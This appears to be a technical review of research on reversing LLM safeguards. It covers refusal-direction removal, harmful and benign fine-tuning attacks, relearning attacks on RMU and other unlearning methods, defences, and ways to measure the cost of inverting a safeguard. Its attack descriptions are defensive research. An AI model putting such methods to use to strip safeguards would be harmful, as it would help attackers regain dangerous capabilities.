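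Labunets ran the experiments on a chat version of OLMo 2 with one billion weights. On 80 fixed requests, the stable rank of the gradients rose as the target refusals used more openings. It was about twice as high in the middle of the network as at the end, so backpropagation to the middle layers did not reduce the variety.

Small gradient steps towards a refusal also moved the activations along the refusal direction r, while steps towards harmful or random text moved them the other way. The match was only partial, as the main axis of these movements had an average cosine of 0.56 with r in the middle of the network. Evidence from earlier versions of the model also fits the explanation, since Labunets found no usable refusal direction in the base model but found one after supervised fine-tuning.

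### Training with one to sixteen openings

For a direct test, Labunets fine-tuned the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions that it would normally answer. Labunets kept the questions the same and divided the refusals as evenly as possible among 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings. With 16 openings, at least one appears three times, so the highest possible stable rank is 40 ÷ 3, or 13.3.

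Labunets stopped each fine-tune when the model first refused at least 60% of the questions, then removed the average refusal direction from its activations. The models trained with more openings had refusal-related activations with a higher stable rank, and removing the direction reduced their refusals less. In two models that Labunets followed through training, removal lowered the refusal rate by at most 55 percentage points with eight openings and 37.5 points with sixteen.

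This is useful evidence of cause, because Labunets varied the refusals' openings. The effect is not large, however. If the rates are shares of the 40 questions, the two models refused 22 and 15 fewer of them after the removal. The result also comes from one small model and an artificial task, with training on one example at a time. Labunets's theory covers only the first token of a refusal and only supervised training, not the reward-based methods that developers often use afterwards.

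The attack was also limited, because Labunets removed only one direction and left attacks on several directions for later work. Wollschläger and colleagues' results for Gemma 2 suggest that removing more directions could restore some of the attack's lost effectiveness. Labunets estimated the direction from the same requests used to measure success, which favoured the attacker. Labunets considers varied openings unlikely to be a complete defence.

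A high rank may not help at all if a developer trains for it directly. Nakamura trained a very small network to give a safe answer in one region of its inputs, and added a training term that pushed the change to spread over more directions. Two strengths of this term produced the same effective rank, about 40% of the maximum. At the weaker strength, the network still gave the safe answer every time after Nakamura removed 80 of its 128 directions, but at the stronger one it did so only 10% of the time after losing 40. The extra directions help only if they carry the safe behaviour, and counting them can't establish that.

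### What fine-tuning does to the refusal direction

Fine-tuning might undo refusal by damaging the same direction that an attacker would remove. Research on fine-tuning with harmless data gives this idea some support. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 versions of eight chat models (8 to 32 billion weights) by training them on ordinary data. In 84 versions, the share of harmful requests the model answered rose by at least 10 percentage points.

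The average difference in activations between harmful and harmless requests, measured at the end of the request, gives a harmfulness direction, which reflects what the request asks for. The same difference measured just before the answer begins gives the refusal direction, which more closely reflects what the model is about to do. In the 84 versions with weaker refusals, the gap between the two kinds of request along the refusal direction shrank to a median of 43% of its original size, compared with 88% in the other versions. Along the harmfulness direction, the gap was 101% of its original size in both groups.

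So these models could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones, even the one that answered 92% of the harmful requests. Harmless fine-tuning had weakened the link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it. This helps explain why a short fine-tune is enough, since it doesn't have to erase anything the model knows about harm.

In runs that ended with weaker refusals, the separation along the refusal direction shrank early. After 25 of the 200 training steps, about half of it had gone at the point just before the answer, but less than half of the change in behaviour had happened. We would expect this order if the loss of separation caused the change in behaviour, but Cao and colleagues make no causal claim. They also tracked whether a request was long or short, which has nothing to do with safety, and this too became harder to read at the same point. Fine-tuning seems to disturb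 most properties there, and refusal more than most when refusals weaken.

Protecting these directions during training gives better evidence of cause. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026) first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on ten harmful examples. As the attack took effect, the model's activations on harmful requests moved away from its refusal cone, and the cone also shifted. They then designed a fine-tuning method that penalises movement along the refusal directions but lets the model change in other directions. Models trained this way resisted harmful requests about as well as the originals and still learned their new tasks.

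Fine-tuning evidently does some of its damage through movement along the refusal directions. But the penalty, like Qi and colleagues' constraint on the opening tokens, works only if whoever runs the fine-tuning includes it.

### The direction can survive without the safety, and the reverse

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) found in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* that keeping the refusal direction in place does not necessarily keep a model safe. They trained models on three harmless tasks in a row and mixed 500 safety examples into each stage. One version learned from written refusals and helpful answers. Another used distillation, learning only to match the original model's predictions on the same examples.

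The table gives the results for Mistral 7B. A cosine of 1 means that the refusal direction hasn't moved.

| Mistral 7B | Cosine with original refusal direction | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.000 | 52.1% |
| Tasks only | 0.737 | 69.6% |
| Tasks and distillation | 0.976 | 46.7% |
| Tasks and written answers | 0.718 | 1.0% |

The refusal direction moved by about the same amount in the least safe model and the safest one. Distillation left the direction almost unchanged, and the distilled model, like the original, answered about half of all harmful requests. Developers therefore can't use how far the direction has moved to judge whether fine-tuning made a model safer or more dangerous.

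In Llama 3 8B, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado re-estimated the refusal direction in each trained model and removed it. This eliminated 71% of refusals in the distilled model but only 6% in the model trained on written answers. Repeated exposure to safety examples had apparently given that model ways to refuse that didn't depend on the direction.

There are three reasons for caution. The researchers estimated the direction at the same place in the model each time, so a better search might have found another that worked. The training also made the model refuse more requests that only sound dangerous, up from 5% to 25% on one test. And Ruellan and Benavides-Prado didn't test whether the new ways of refusing would survive a hostile fine-tune.

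### Hostile fine-tuning finds other routes

In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined hostile fine-tuning in six models. After training on 100 harmful examples, none of the models refused more than 6% of harmful requests. The researchers then tried to restore refusal by editing the models' activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, putting the original refusal direction back recovered little of the refusal, while replacing all the activations at a suitable layer restored it. The attack had therefore done more than weaken r. In OLMo 2 13B, however, a correction along one direction could restore as much refusal as the full replacement.

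Lee and colleagues next tested whether they could defend the models at the point where they could restore refusal. They froze every layer up to that point, which was half or more of each model, and repeated the attack on the remaining layers. Refusals again fell to 3% or less in all six models, and the damage had moved into the unfrozen layers.

Freezing did slow the attack. Llama kept most of its refusals after ten harmful examples and lost them by twenty-five. The attacked models also gave more answers that were not refusals but that a safety classifier rated safe. These rose from 7% to 30% of answers across the six models, and two thirds of them included a legal or ethical warning. Freezing could help a company whose customers upload a few harmful examples by accident, but it would not stop a customer who can add more.

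The attack's weight change, ΔW, was concentrated in a few directions, at least initially. After short fine-tunes of four models, deleting the two strongest directions of ΔW restored refusals to 76–100%, while deleting two random directions never brought them above 26%. On Llama, however, the same deletion recovered only about a third of the original refusals after longer attack training, and none when the attacker deliberately spread the change over the sixteen directions that the LoRA allowed. The spread attack produced as many unsafe answers as the ordinary one.

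An attacker can therefore choose whether to undo refusal with a concentrated change or a spread-out one. If concentration were the reason fine-tuning takes little effort, the spread-out attack should have been harder.

### Which kind of reversal becomes more expensive

Spreading refusal over more directions probably makes it harder to remove by steering or by the equivalent weight edit. Labunets's fine-tunes support this, and gpt-oss-20b, a much larger model, is an extreme case. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that the best single direction removed only 4% of that model's refusals on new requests while leaving the answers coherent. Another direction stopped refusals far more often, but only by turning the model's output into nonsense.

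Even when no single direction can remove refusal, training may still reverse it, as OpenAI showed with its hostile fine-tuning of gpt-oss, although that test simulated a well-funded attacker. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) describes refusal as spread over many directions but still fragile at the start of the answer.

The best reason to expect varied openings to give some benefit against fine-tuning is Huang and colleagues' finding that varied safe answers slowed the later loss of safety, though their explanation doesn't involve the rank of the activations. Other researchers trained a model to withstand direction removal and found that this did not protect it against fine-tuning. Labunets did not test whether varied openings help. Someone could settle this by fine-tuning models trained with one opening and with sixteen, and counting how many harmful examples it takes before each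 stops refusing.

Hardening a model against direction removal also has a limit, because an attacker can switch to the next easiest way of inverting the safety training. Direction removal is attractive partly because it needs no harmful answers to train on, but fine-tuning doesn't always need them either. When Cao and colleagues trained all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary instructions, the share of harmful requests that it answered rose from 0.7% to as much as 84%. Customers of a fine-tuning service can already use this method, even though they can't access the model's activations.

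## Unlearning and representation rerouting: knowledge removed or hidden

Refusal training leaves a model able to answer harmful requests, while RMU and representation rerouting are designed to disrupt the activations it needs to answer them. If the model then produces gibberish, the knowledge may be gone from its weights, or something may be blocking access to it. The output looks the same in both cases, but blocked knowledge would probably be easier to restore than removed knowledge.

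### How the two methods act on activations

Both methods fine-tune a model to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from what its developer wants. Let h₀ be the original model's activations at a chosen layer for one token, and let h be the activations of the model in training for the same token. RMU's loss is

(average of ‖h − c·u‖² on dangerous text) + α × (average of ‖h − h₀‖² on other text)

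The double bars denote a vector's length. Before training, the developer picks a random direction u of length 1, a large number c and a weight α. The first part of the loss pulls the activations on all dangerous text towards the same meaningless point, c·u. The second part keeps the activations on other text where they were before training.

Zou and colleagues introduced representation rerouting in 2024. Its loss is

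β × (average of max(0, cos(h, h₀)) on harmful text) + γ × (average of ‖h − h₀‖ on other text)

where β and γ are weights. This loss has no fixed target. Its first half reaches zero as soon as h is at right angles to h₀ or points away from it. If h₀ is (3, 4) for some harmful text, then (4, −3) and (−8, 6) would both do, because each has a cosine of 0 with (3, 4). With u = (1, 0) and c = 20, RMU would pull the activations towards (20, 0), for this text and for every other dangerous one.

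Both methods in effect build a form of steering into the weights. Ordinary steering makes the same change whatever the input, but RMU trains the model to add a large vector only when the text is dangerous. Rerouting trains it to remove whatever the activations have in common with h₀, which differs from one text to the next. Neither loss depends on what the weights still contain, so a model can bring either close to zero by scrambling its activations at one layer while other layers keep what they learned about the subject.

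### The dispute over whether RMU is shallow

In *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, Arditi and Chughtai (2024) compared the seven-billion-weight model Zephyr with a version that RMU's developers had trained to forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity. On hazardous prompts, the two models' activations began to differ sharply at the layer where RMU applies its loss, and the unlearned model's activations were unusually large there. Arditi and Chughtai averaged the difference for each subject to get two "junk" directions, then removed both from the unlearned model's activations without further training.

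After the edit, the unlearned model answered hazardous questions in coherent sentences instead of gibberish, but the answers weren't always true. When asked about a mutation that makes influenza resistant to a drug, it said none was known, although the original model had named one. On WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help with biological or cyber attacks, the edit restored about 71% of the accuracy the model had lost through RMU in biology and about 45% in cybersecurity.

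Much of RMU's effect therefore came from an obstruction that removing two directions could lift, but some of the effect remained. Arditi and Chughtai suggested that RMU had turned neurons that once handled hazardous content into producers of junk, which destroyed their old function. Their preliminary tests of this idea were inconclusive. Finding the junk directions also required the original model, which an attacker wouldn't have if the developer had released only the unlearned version.

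One of RMU's authors replied that their paper had mostly considered fine-tuning services. There, a customer fine-tunes a model through the company's interface and the company applies unlearning afterwards, so the customer never trains or edits the unlearned weights. The paper had therefore tested RMU against an automated search for jailbreaks and against probes, which are simple classifiers used to try to read the knowledge from the activations. The same author wondered whether RMU should still count as unlearning, and thought "circuit breaking" might describe it better. Another author later added that the paper had acknowledged RMU's weakness against people with access to the weights and demonstrated it in an experiment.

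This is a good defence of RMU as one step in a service that the company fully controls, but it doesn't help a developer who applies RMU and then publishes the weights.

RMU's obstruction also seems to differ from ordinary refusal. The LessWrong post *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* examined six models that had unlearned hazardous biology by different methods, but could extract a clean refusal direction from only one. Removing that direction cut the model's refusals from 98% to 0%.

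### Retraining on some facts and testing the others

A better test for hidden knowledge gives the attacker some of the removed facts and checks whether others come back. Deeb and Roger designed one using facts that barely help in guessing one another, such as the years of historical events. Suppose a developer makes a model forget the years of 785 events. The attacker retrains the model on 628 of them, and the researchers test it on the remaining 157. Retraining can't teach the model the answers to the test, so if its accuracy rises, it must still have held them.

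Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 8B and tried four sets of facts: historical events, general knowledge with different subjects in each group, WMDP questions with the overlapping ones removed, and the invented birthdays. They tested RMU and two other unlearning methods, one that trains a model to predict the unwanted text badly while still predicting other text well, and one that trains it on wrong answers. The unlearning data stated the facts in ordinary prose, while the retraining and the test used multiple-choice questions, so a method couldn't succeed by suppressing one format. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on other material fell by no more than 5%.

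They measured the result with a recovery rate:

accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

Both models get the same practice at the format, so practice alone can't explain a high recovery rate. The headline figure of at least 88% for facts from pretraining uses this measure. It slightly overstates recovery, because random guessing gets about a quarter of four-option questions right. If the original model scores 60%, a recovery rate of 88% means a score of about 53%, which is roughly 80% of the way from guessing to the original score and still far from removal. Even when RMU was strong enough to cut accuracy on other material to 25%, retraining brought back most of the historical dates.

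The birthdays were an exception, because the recovery rate stayed high for RMU but fell below 35%, close to chance, for the other two methods. The model had learned the birthdays by fine-tuning shortly before, and Deeb and Roger suspect that such knowledge is more superficial and easier to undo. They therefore warn that testing an unlearning method on newly taught facts can make it look better than it would on knowledge from pretraining.

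They also ran their test on a model in which they knew the knowledge was only hidden. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it forget some of them by training only the second half. The second stage left the first half unchanged, so the knowledge was still there. They also trained the model to retain other people's birthdays, which pushed it towards hiding the facts person by person. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%.

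The test could still miss hidden knowledge. If a method hid each fact in a separate part of the model, uncovering some facts might not uncover the rest. The discussion under Roger's post *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (2024) raises the more worrying possibility of a model that gives out dangerous facts only when the prompt contains a password. If someone also made that model hard to fine-tune, retraining would recover nothing, and the facts would appear to be gone. So even if a method is hard to invert, that doesn't prove it removed the knowledge.

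### From 0% back to the original score

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) show in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* how misleading a model's output can be. They trained Yi-6B, a model with six billion weights, to forget scientific abstracts and computer code in 100 successive rounds of gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training so that the model's predictions get worse. The model's accuracy on that text fell from 78.9% to 0%.

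Four attempts to recover the text without further training failed. Rounding the weights to four bits left accuracy at 0%, and paraphrasing, a jailbreak prompt and five examples in the prompt never raised it above 0.03%. Fine-tuning on the forgotten text brought accuracy back to 78.2%.

This model lost much more than the text it was supposed to forget. At a slightly lower learning rate, its accuracy on text it was meant to keep had already dropped from 65.5% to 6.2%. Clever prompts unsurprisingly don't work on a model that can barely predict any text, so anyone who had tested it only with prompts would have thought the unlearning permanent.

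Xu and colleagues also varied the data used for relearning. The table gives accuracy on the forgotten text, in percent.

| Amount of relearning data, relative to the forgotten text | Forgotten text itself | Text the model was meant to keep | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 30% | 75.8 | 11.2 | 6.5 |
| 60% | 77.1 | 45.2 | 38.8 |
| 100% | 79.2 | 75.9 | 65.7 |

Training on unrelated text restored most of the accuracy, even though it can't have taught the model the missing abstracts and code. The model may still have remembered them, or it may have regained its general command of English and code, which presumably lets it predict much of a paper it has never seen. Distinguishing these explanations would require the score of a model that never trained on these texts, and retraining a model without them is too expensive. The experiment shows that the collapse was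 reversible, but it is weaker evidence than Deeb and Roger's that specific knowledge survived.

The RMU results show less collapse. At the gentlest setting, accuracy was 48.9% on the forgotten text and 58.6% on the text to keep, and relearning returned both to about their original levels. At the harshest setting, both fell to 5% or less. Relearning then raised accuracy to 56.8% on the text to keep but only 45.5% on the forgotten text, so some of the damage to the target lasted.

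Xu and colleagues found one case of what they call seemingly irreversible forgetting without general collapse. A method that changes only the most influential weights cut accuracy on the forgotten text to 27.8%, and relearning on unrelated text raised it only to 31.5%. But the model's accuracy on the text it was meant to retain ended at 53.5%, a substantial loss. The relearning data also contained none of the forgotten text, whereas a tenth of that text was enough to restore performance in the main experiments.

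### Telling resistance from collapse

A ruined model can look like one whose safeguards are very hard to reverse, because a short fine-tune won't restore anything. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, propose a way to tell the two apart. For each weight θᵢ, they calculate

Fᵢ = average of (∂L/∂θᵢ)²

where L is the model's prediction error on a text. Fᵢ is large when a small change in that weight would have a large effect on the error. They then measure how much the whole list of these values changed during unlearning, as a percentage of its original size. They do this separately for the forgotten subject, for neighbouring material that the model should keep, and for general text from Wikipedia.

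Researchers applied 12 unlearning methods to Llama 3.1 8B, targeting hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge, and ran the same relearning attack on 11 of the resulting models.

| Unlearning methods | Change on the forgotten subject | Change on general text | Accuracy regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three that barely altered the model | under 0.1% | under 1% | about 0 points |
| RMU | 7.1% | 0.2% | 27 points |
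| Adaptive-RMU, a variant of RMU | 6.4% | 0.5% | 30 points |
| Three that ruined the model, including gradient ascent | 3–14% | 11–15% | 0–1 points |

The large change on general text shows which models were ruined. Judged by the last column alone, those models would look the most resistant. The new measure isn't essential for identifying them, because they also lost much of their general accuracy, which an ordinary test of general ability would have shown. The damage was also more lasting than the collapse that Xu and colleagues reversed, although the harshest gradient ascent runs in that study were equally hard to repair.

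Across the 11 models, those that changed more on the forgotten subject tended to recover more (a rank correlation of 0.65), which is the opposite of what one would expect if a big change meant that the knowledge had gone. The models that barely changed probably account for much of the correlation, because they had forgotten nothing and so had nothing to regain. Ataee and Triantafillou caution that their measure detects change, not removal.

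Their figures for RMU also support the idea that it blocks knowledge with junk. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose about ten-thousand-fold on the forgotten subjects, about a hundredfold on neighbouring material and not at all on general text. Ignorance alone wouldn't cause such a large rise on the forgotten subjects, because a model that had never seen virology could still predict the grammar and common words of a virology paper.

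### Why relearning reverses some changes sooner

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* that unlearning is easy to reverse because it changes the activations along the wrong directions. They find the directions along which the original model's activations on the text to be forgotten vary most. These directions are v₁, v₂ and so on, from strongest to weakest, and σₖ is the standard deviation of the activations along vₖ, which is proportional to a singular value of the matrix of activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first few directions account for nearly all the variation. Their theorem is as follows.

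1. Treat the model as linear near its starting point. A small change Δθ in the weights changes the activations by J Δθ, where J records how strongly each activation responds to each weight.
2. A training step on one text changes the activations on another by −η J J′ᵀ g. Here η is the step size, J′ is the same record for the training text, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations. Assume that J J′ᵀ is roughly the same number κ times the identity matrix for every pair of texts. The change is then −ηκg.
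3. Assume that the gradients vary along the same directions as the activations, so that the average squared gradient along vₖ is proportional to σₖ². Unlearning then mostly changes the strong directions.
4. Assume that the attacker's data has the same strong directions. After T steps of relearning, the share of the unlearning change that remains along vₖ is about exp(−rσₖ²T), where r is a constant.
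5. To leave only a share δ, set exp(−rσₖ²T) = δ. This gives T = ln(1/δ) / (rσₖ²).

The number of steps therefore grows as σ⁻² log(1/δ). If 10 steps reverse 95% of the change along one direction, reversing 95% along a direction ten times weaker takes 1,000 steps. The first 10 steps reverse only about 3% of the change along the weaker direction.

Step 4 is the weak point of the proof because Xiao and colleagues state the exponential rate without really deriving it, and a large average squared gradient doesn't by itself make a change shrink exponentially. A simpler case shows how such a rate can arise. Suppose unlearning adds an error E to one weight matrix, and relearning reduces the average of ½‖Ea‖², where a is the matrix's input, with mean zero. Each step of size η multiplies the error along an input direction of variance σ² by 1 − ησ², so after T steps about exp(−ησ²T) of it remains. Xiao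 and colleagues use a similar calculation to explain a different defence.

The other assumptions are strong too. The assumption about J J′ᵀ holds exactly only for infinitely wide networks, and the linear approximation is reasonable only while the weights change little. The rate applies to plain gradient descent with a constant step size, but an attacker can use a training method that enlarges small gradients, which might narrow the hundredfold gap. Step 3 looks doubtful for RMU in particular, because the proof assumes the target vector is small and RMU makes it large by design.

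The measurements fit the theory better than these objections might suggest. With both RMU and other methods, relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change along the strongest directions and much less along weak ones. If the theory is right, the speed of reversal depends more on the strength of the directions in a change than on their number. Relearning could quickly reverse a change spread over many strong directions but take a long time to reverse one confined to a single weak direction. Low rank would then not be the main reason that relearning takes so little training.

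### The defence built on the theorem

The defence, minor component unlearning, removes the average activation and the few strongest directions from h before calculating the unlearning loss, so training has to work mainly through the weaker directions. Xiao and colleagues added it to RMU and to MLP Breaking, a method closely related to representation rerouting that trains the output of one part of each layer to be at right angles to the original output.

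They also combined it with CIR, an earlier method that removes strong directions from the training updates rather than from the loss. A rival addition, SAM, looks for weights where small changes barely affect the loss. The table shows percent accuracy on held-out facts after an attack like Deeb and Roger's, so lower is better for the defender.

| Unlearning method | Cybersecurity | Biology | Historical dates |
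|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| RMU | 54.6 | 49.8 | 64.3 |
| RMU + minor components | 53.9 | 48.7 | 54.9 |
| MLP Breaking | 55.8 | 58.8 | 51.5 |
| MLP Breaking + minor components | 52.0 | 57.5 | 49.5 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 37.2 | 29.7 | 39.4 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + minor components | 31.6 | 26.4 | 30.9 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 28.5 | 31.4 | 36.9 |

Without CIR, the defence lowered accuracy on the two dangerous subjects by less than four points. When combined with CIR, it lowered accuracy by a further three to nine points, but CIR accounted for most of the total drop. SAM did better on cybersecurity.

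After the attack, the best combination's accuracy in biology was still close to the 25% expected from guessing, while its score on a general knowledge test had fallen only from 65.1% to 64.5%. But the held-out sets contained only about 41 questions on cybersecurity and 29 on biology, so a gap of three points means little. Xiao and colleagues also chose the number of directions to remove based on accuracy after relearning, which favours their method.

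To test whether the strength of the removed directions matters, Xiao and colleagues started from MLP Breaking with CIR and removed the same number of middling or random directions instead of the strongest ones. Cybersecurity accuracy after the attack was about 37%, no better than with CIR alone. This supports the theory, although the test set was just as small. Xiao and colleagues also argue that an attacker couldn't rely on longer training to reverse changes along weak directions, even though the formula for the rate, taken alone, implies that enough steps would do so. Weak directions mostly carry details peculiar to each text, so different training examples pull the activations different ways along them, and these pulls average out however long the training lasts.

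### What the speed of relearning shows

If a model quickly regains knowledge that the retraining data couldn't have taught it, that knowledge was probably still in the model. Such data is easy to construct for facts such as dates, but not for skills. Suppose a developer removes the multiplication table from a model and an attacker retrains the model on half the entries. If it then gets the other half right, it may have recovered stored answers, or it may have learned to multiply. Deeb and Roger accept that, for this reason, their test doesn't cover abilities such as programming.

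Dangerous subjects often mix facts with reasoning, which makes some results hard to interpret. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, found that training an unlearned model on public medical articles could lead it to produce harmful output. The articles may have restored access to knowledge that unlearning had only hidden, or they may have taught the model related facts from which it could work out the rest. Feng, Xu and colleagues, in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, object that some tests put substantial new information into the model.

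A reader of Roger's post thought that even perfect removal might be quick to reverse. If someone cut everything about Harry Potter out of a model, the remaining knowledge might still fit the missing facts so closely that a little training on the books would restore them. A reply under the post said this would be little comfort, since an attacker might be able to infer the missing facts from what remained. If a developer replaced every fact with its opposite, an attacker could swap the answers back. By Deeb and Roger's definition, this wouldn't count as removal, because the final weights would still depend on the facts.

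Slow relearning is just as ambiguous. It may mean that the knowledge is gone, or that the model is broken, as the ruined models in Ataee and Triantafillou's tests were. Cheng and Amiri's results in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) also suggest that most unlearning methods produce a model that works differently from one retrained without the data. They moved in a straight line from one model's weights to another's and checked whether performance held up along the way, which tends to happen when two models work in similar ways.

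Few developers can compare an unlearned model with one that never had the knowledge, because training the second model means repeating pretraining without the dangerous material.

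## Measuring the cost to invert

A developer can measure how much effort it takes to restore knowledge even without being able to tell whether it is gone or only hidden. Researchers have used different units, baselines and sets of attacks to measure this, so a method that looks strong in one paper can look weak in another.

### What to count

Early work on unlearning measured relearn time, which the survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) defines as the number of epochs (complete passes through the forgotten data) that an unlearned model needs to regain the original model's accuracy. A later measure, the Anamnesis Index, only requires the model to come within a margin of that accuracy.

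Counting examples makes sense when harmful data is scarce. But two attackers with the same eight examples can use very different amounts of compute, because they can train on the examples repeatedly.

The number of training steps needed to invert safety training depends on how many examples each step processes. Sixty steps of six examples process 360 examples, and so do six steps of sixty. The learning rate matters even more.

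Measuring computation accounts for the size of both the training step and the model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for every token, so a step on a 70-billion-weight model takes ten times as much computation as the same step on a 7-billion-weight one. This measure still omits hardware requirements. Researchers at FAR.AI tested *The Safety Gap Toolkit* on a machine with eight high-end GPUs, but their software couldn't fine-tune the 405-billion-weight Llama on it, so they had to write a separate procedure for a compressed copy.

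All of this, including failed attempts, can be measured in money. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) does this for jailbreaks. Its score is the expected spending of an attacker who tries candidate jailbreaks from a pool until one succeeds on a set share of the requests in a given subject. The attacker screens each candidate on a few requests (eight per subject in the tests) before paying for a full check. The calculation gives near-duplicates less weight than distinct jailbreaks.

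The same approach would work for fine-tuning. If a training run costs $5 and one in ten choices of settings succeeds, an attacker who picks settings at random should expect to spend about $50. A paper that reported only the successful run would put the cost at $5. A budget in dollars also goes out of date as computing gets cheaper.

Description length measures information in bits. The program lengths that Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured are one version. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) builds on another, which scores each training example just before the model trains on it, counting more bits when the model gives the right answer a lower probability. The aim is to distinguish bringing out an ability the model already has from teaching it a new one.

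Suppose two models start by guessing on questions with four options, so encoding each right answer takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits. One model already knows the subject and only has to learn the format, so it becomes 90% confident in the right answers after 10 questions. The other has to learn the subject itself and needs 1,000 questions to get there. At 90% confidence, encoding a right answer takes 0.15 bits. The total excess over that final rate is about 18 bits for the first model and about 1,850 for the second, although both scored 25% at the start. Like program length, this measure leaves out the work of finding the examples.

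### Why a measured cost is an upper bound

The true cost is a minimum over everything an attacker could try. In their work on whether removing information slows recovery, Rosati and colleagues write this out for training steps. Take a family of attacks, 𝔄, in which each attack A specifies the optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight changes), the step size and the weights to train. Let τ(θ; A) be the first step at which attack A on the released weights θ brings the average error on the harmful task down to a target. The cost is then

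τ(θ) = the smallest τ(θ; A) over all A in 𝔄

Adding an attack to the family can lower the cost to invert but never raise it, so any measured cost is an upper bound. Showing that a model is hard to change requires a lower bound that holds for every attack in the family, which Rosati and colleagues call a robust certificate. A bound for a single attack is attack-relative.

The family also includes attacks that first rescale a model's weights. Rescaling sped up recovery in BERT-Tiny without changing the model's outputs. Part of each layer in a language model multiplies numbers called queries by numbers called keys and uses only the product, so doubling all the query weights and halving all the key weights leaves every output the same.

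Rescaling q and k changes how fast the model learns, even if their product, the score, stays the same. Plain gradient descent changes q in proportion to k, and k in proportion to q, so a small step changes the score in proportion to q² + k². Changing q and k from 1 and 1 to 8 and ⅛ keeps the score at 1 but raises that sum from 2 to about 64, so the same step size changes the score about 32 times as much.

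Rosati and colleagues tried this on two models from *Deep Ignorance*, each with 6.9 billion weights. One was pretrained on ordinary text and the other on text filtered to exclude hazardous biology. As released, the ordinary model took a median of 125 updates to get 60% of the attack's training questions right, and the filtered model took 150. Rescaling increased the ordinary model's median to 225 updates, while rescaling in the opposite direction reduced the filtered model's to 125.

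The rescaling took one pass over the query and key weights and no training data. A developer could therefore raise a model's step count by 80% without making it any safer, and an attacker could reverse the change just as easily. These attacks used plain gradient descent, and the effect may differ with the optimisers most people use for language models.

### One attack at five learning rates

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, show how much a step count can depend on a single setting. They collected published models that other researchers had treated to remove hazardous biology knowledge. They trained all the weights of each model on 1,020 questions from the biology part of WMDP and tested it on 255 others. A run ended when accuracy passed 60%, when the model broke down, or after 510 steps (three passes through the training questions,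 at six questions per step).

The table gives the average number of steps over three runs. It covers RMU, representation rerouting (RR) and three other ways of suppressing knowledge (ELM, RepNoise and GradDiff), as well as TAR, which trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. The ratios in brackets, which are not in the paper, are each step count divided by the untreated model's at the same learning rate.

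| Method | Accuracy before | 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama 3.1 8B) | 48% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 20% | 120 (1.3) | 33 (1.1) | 30 (1.5) | 23 (1.2) | 20 (2.0) |
| RR | 25% | 300 (3.2) | 33 (1.1) | 30 (1.5) | 23 (1.2) | 23 (2.3) |
| RMU | 26% | over 510 (over 5.5) | 40 (1.3) | 33 (1.7) | 30 (1.5) | 23 (2.3) |
| RepNoise | 33% | over 510 (over 5.5) | 40 (1.3) | 30 (1.5) | 30 (1.5) | 33 (3.3) |
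| GradDiff | 23% | over 510 (over 5.5) | 223 (7.4) | 90 (4.5) | 70 (3.5) | 50 (5.0) |
| TAR | 29% | over 510 (over 5.5) | 126 (4.2) | 76 (3.8) | 66 (3.3) | 66 (6.6) |

At the lowest learning rate, TAR's accuracy rose only from 29.0% to 30.7% in 510 steps, but at ten times that rate the safeguard lasted 66 steps. Anyone who tested it only at the lowest rate would therefore report a very durable safeguard. The untreated model also took almost five times as long at the lowest rate as at 10⁻⁵, so part of TAR's apparent resistance came from the low learning rate.

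An attacker can choose the best rate for each model, so the fairest ratio compares the lowest figure in each row. By that measure, TAR multiplies the number of steps needed by 6.6, and RR and RMU by 2.3. These improvements are real, but they start from a tiny base. Sixty-six steps use 396 questions, less than half of one pass through the training set. If a question runs to 150 tokens, the rule of thumb gives about 3 × 10¹⁵ operations, which a current data-centre GPU can perform in well under a minute.

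Small differences in the table mean little. The counts appear to be averages of multiples of ten, which suggests that the researchers checked accuracy every ten steps, so 23 is hardly different from 20. A few averages also include runs that hit the limit. GradDiff's average of 223 has a standard deviation of 248, which is what we would expect if one run stopped at 510 steps and the others succeeded after about 80.

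### Why each model needs its own baseline

The untreated row matters partly because the untreated model started at 48%, below the 60% target. Even a model that had forgotten nothing had to learn something new to pass. The treated models' step counts include that extra learning, so they overstate how many steps it takes to get back to the original score.

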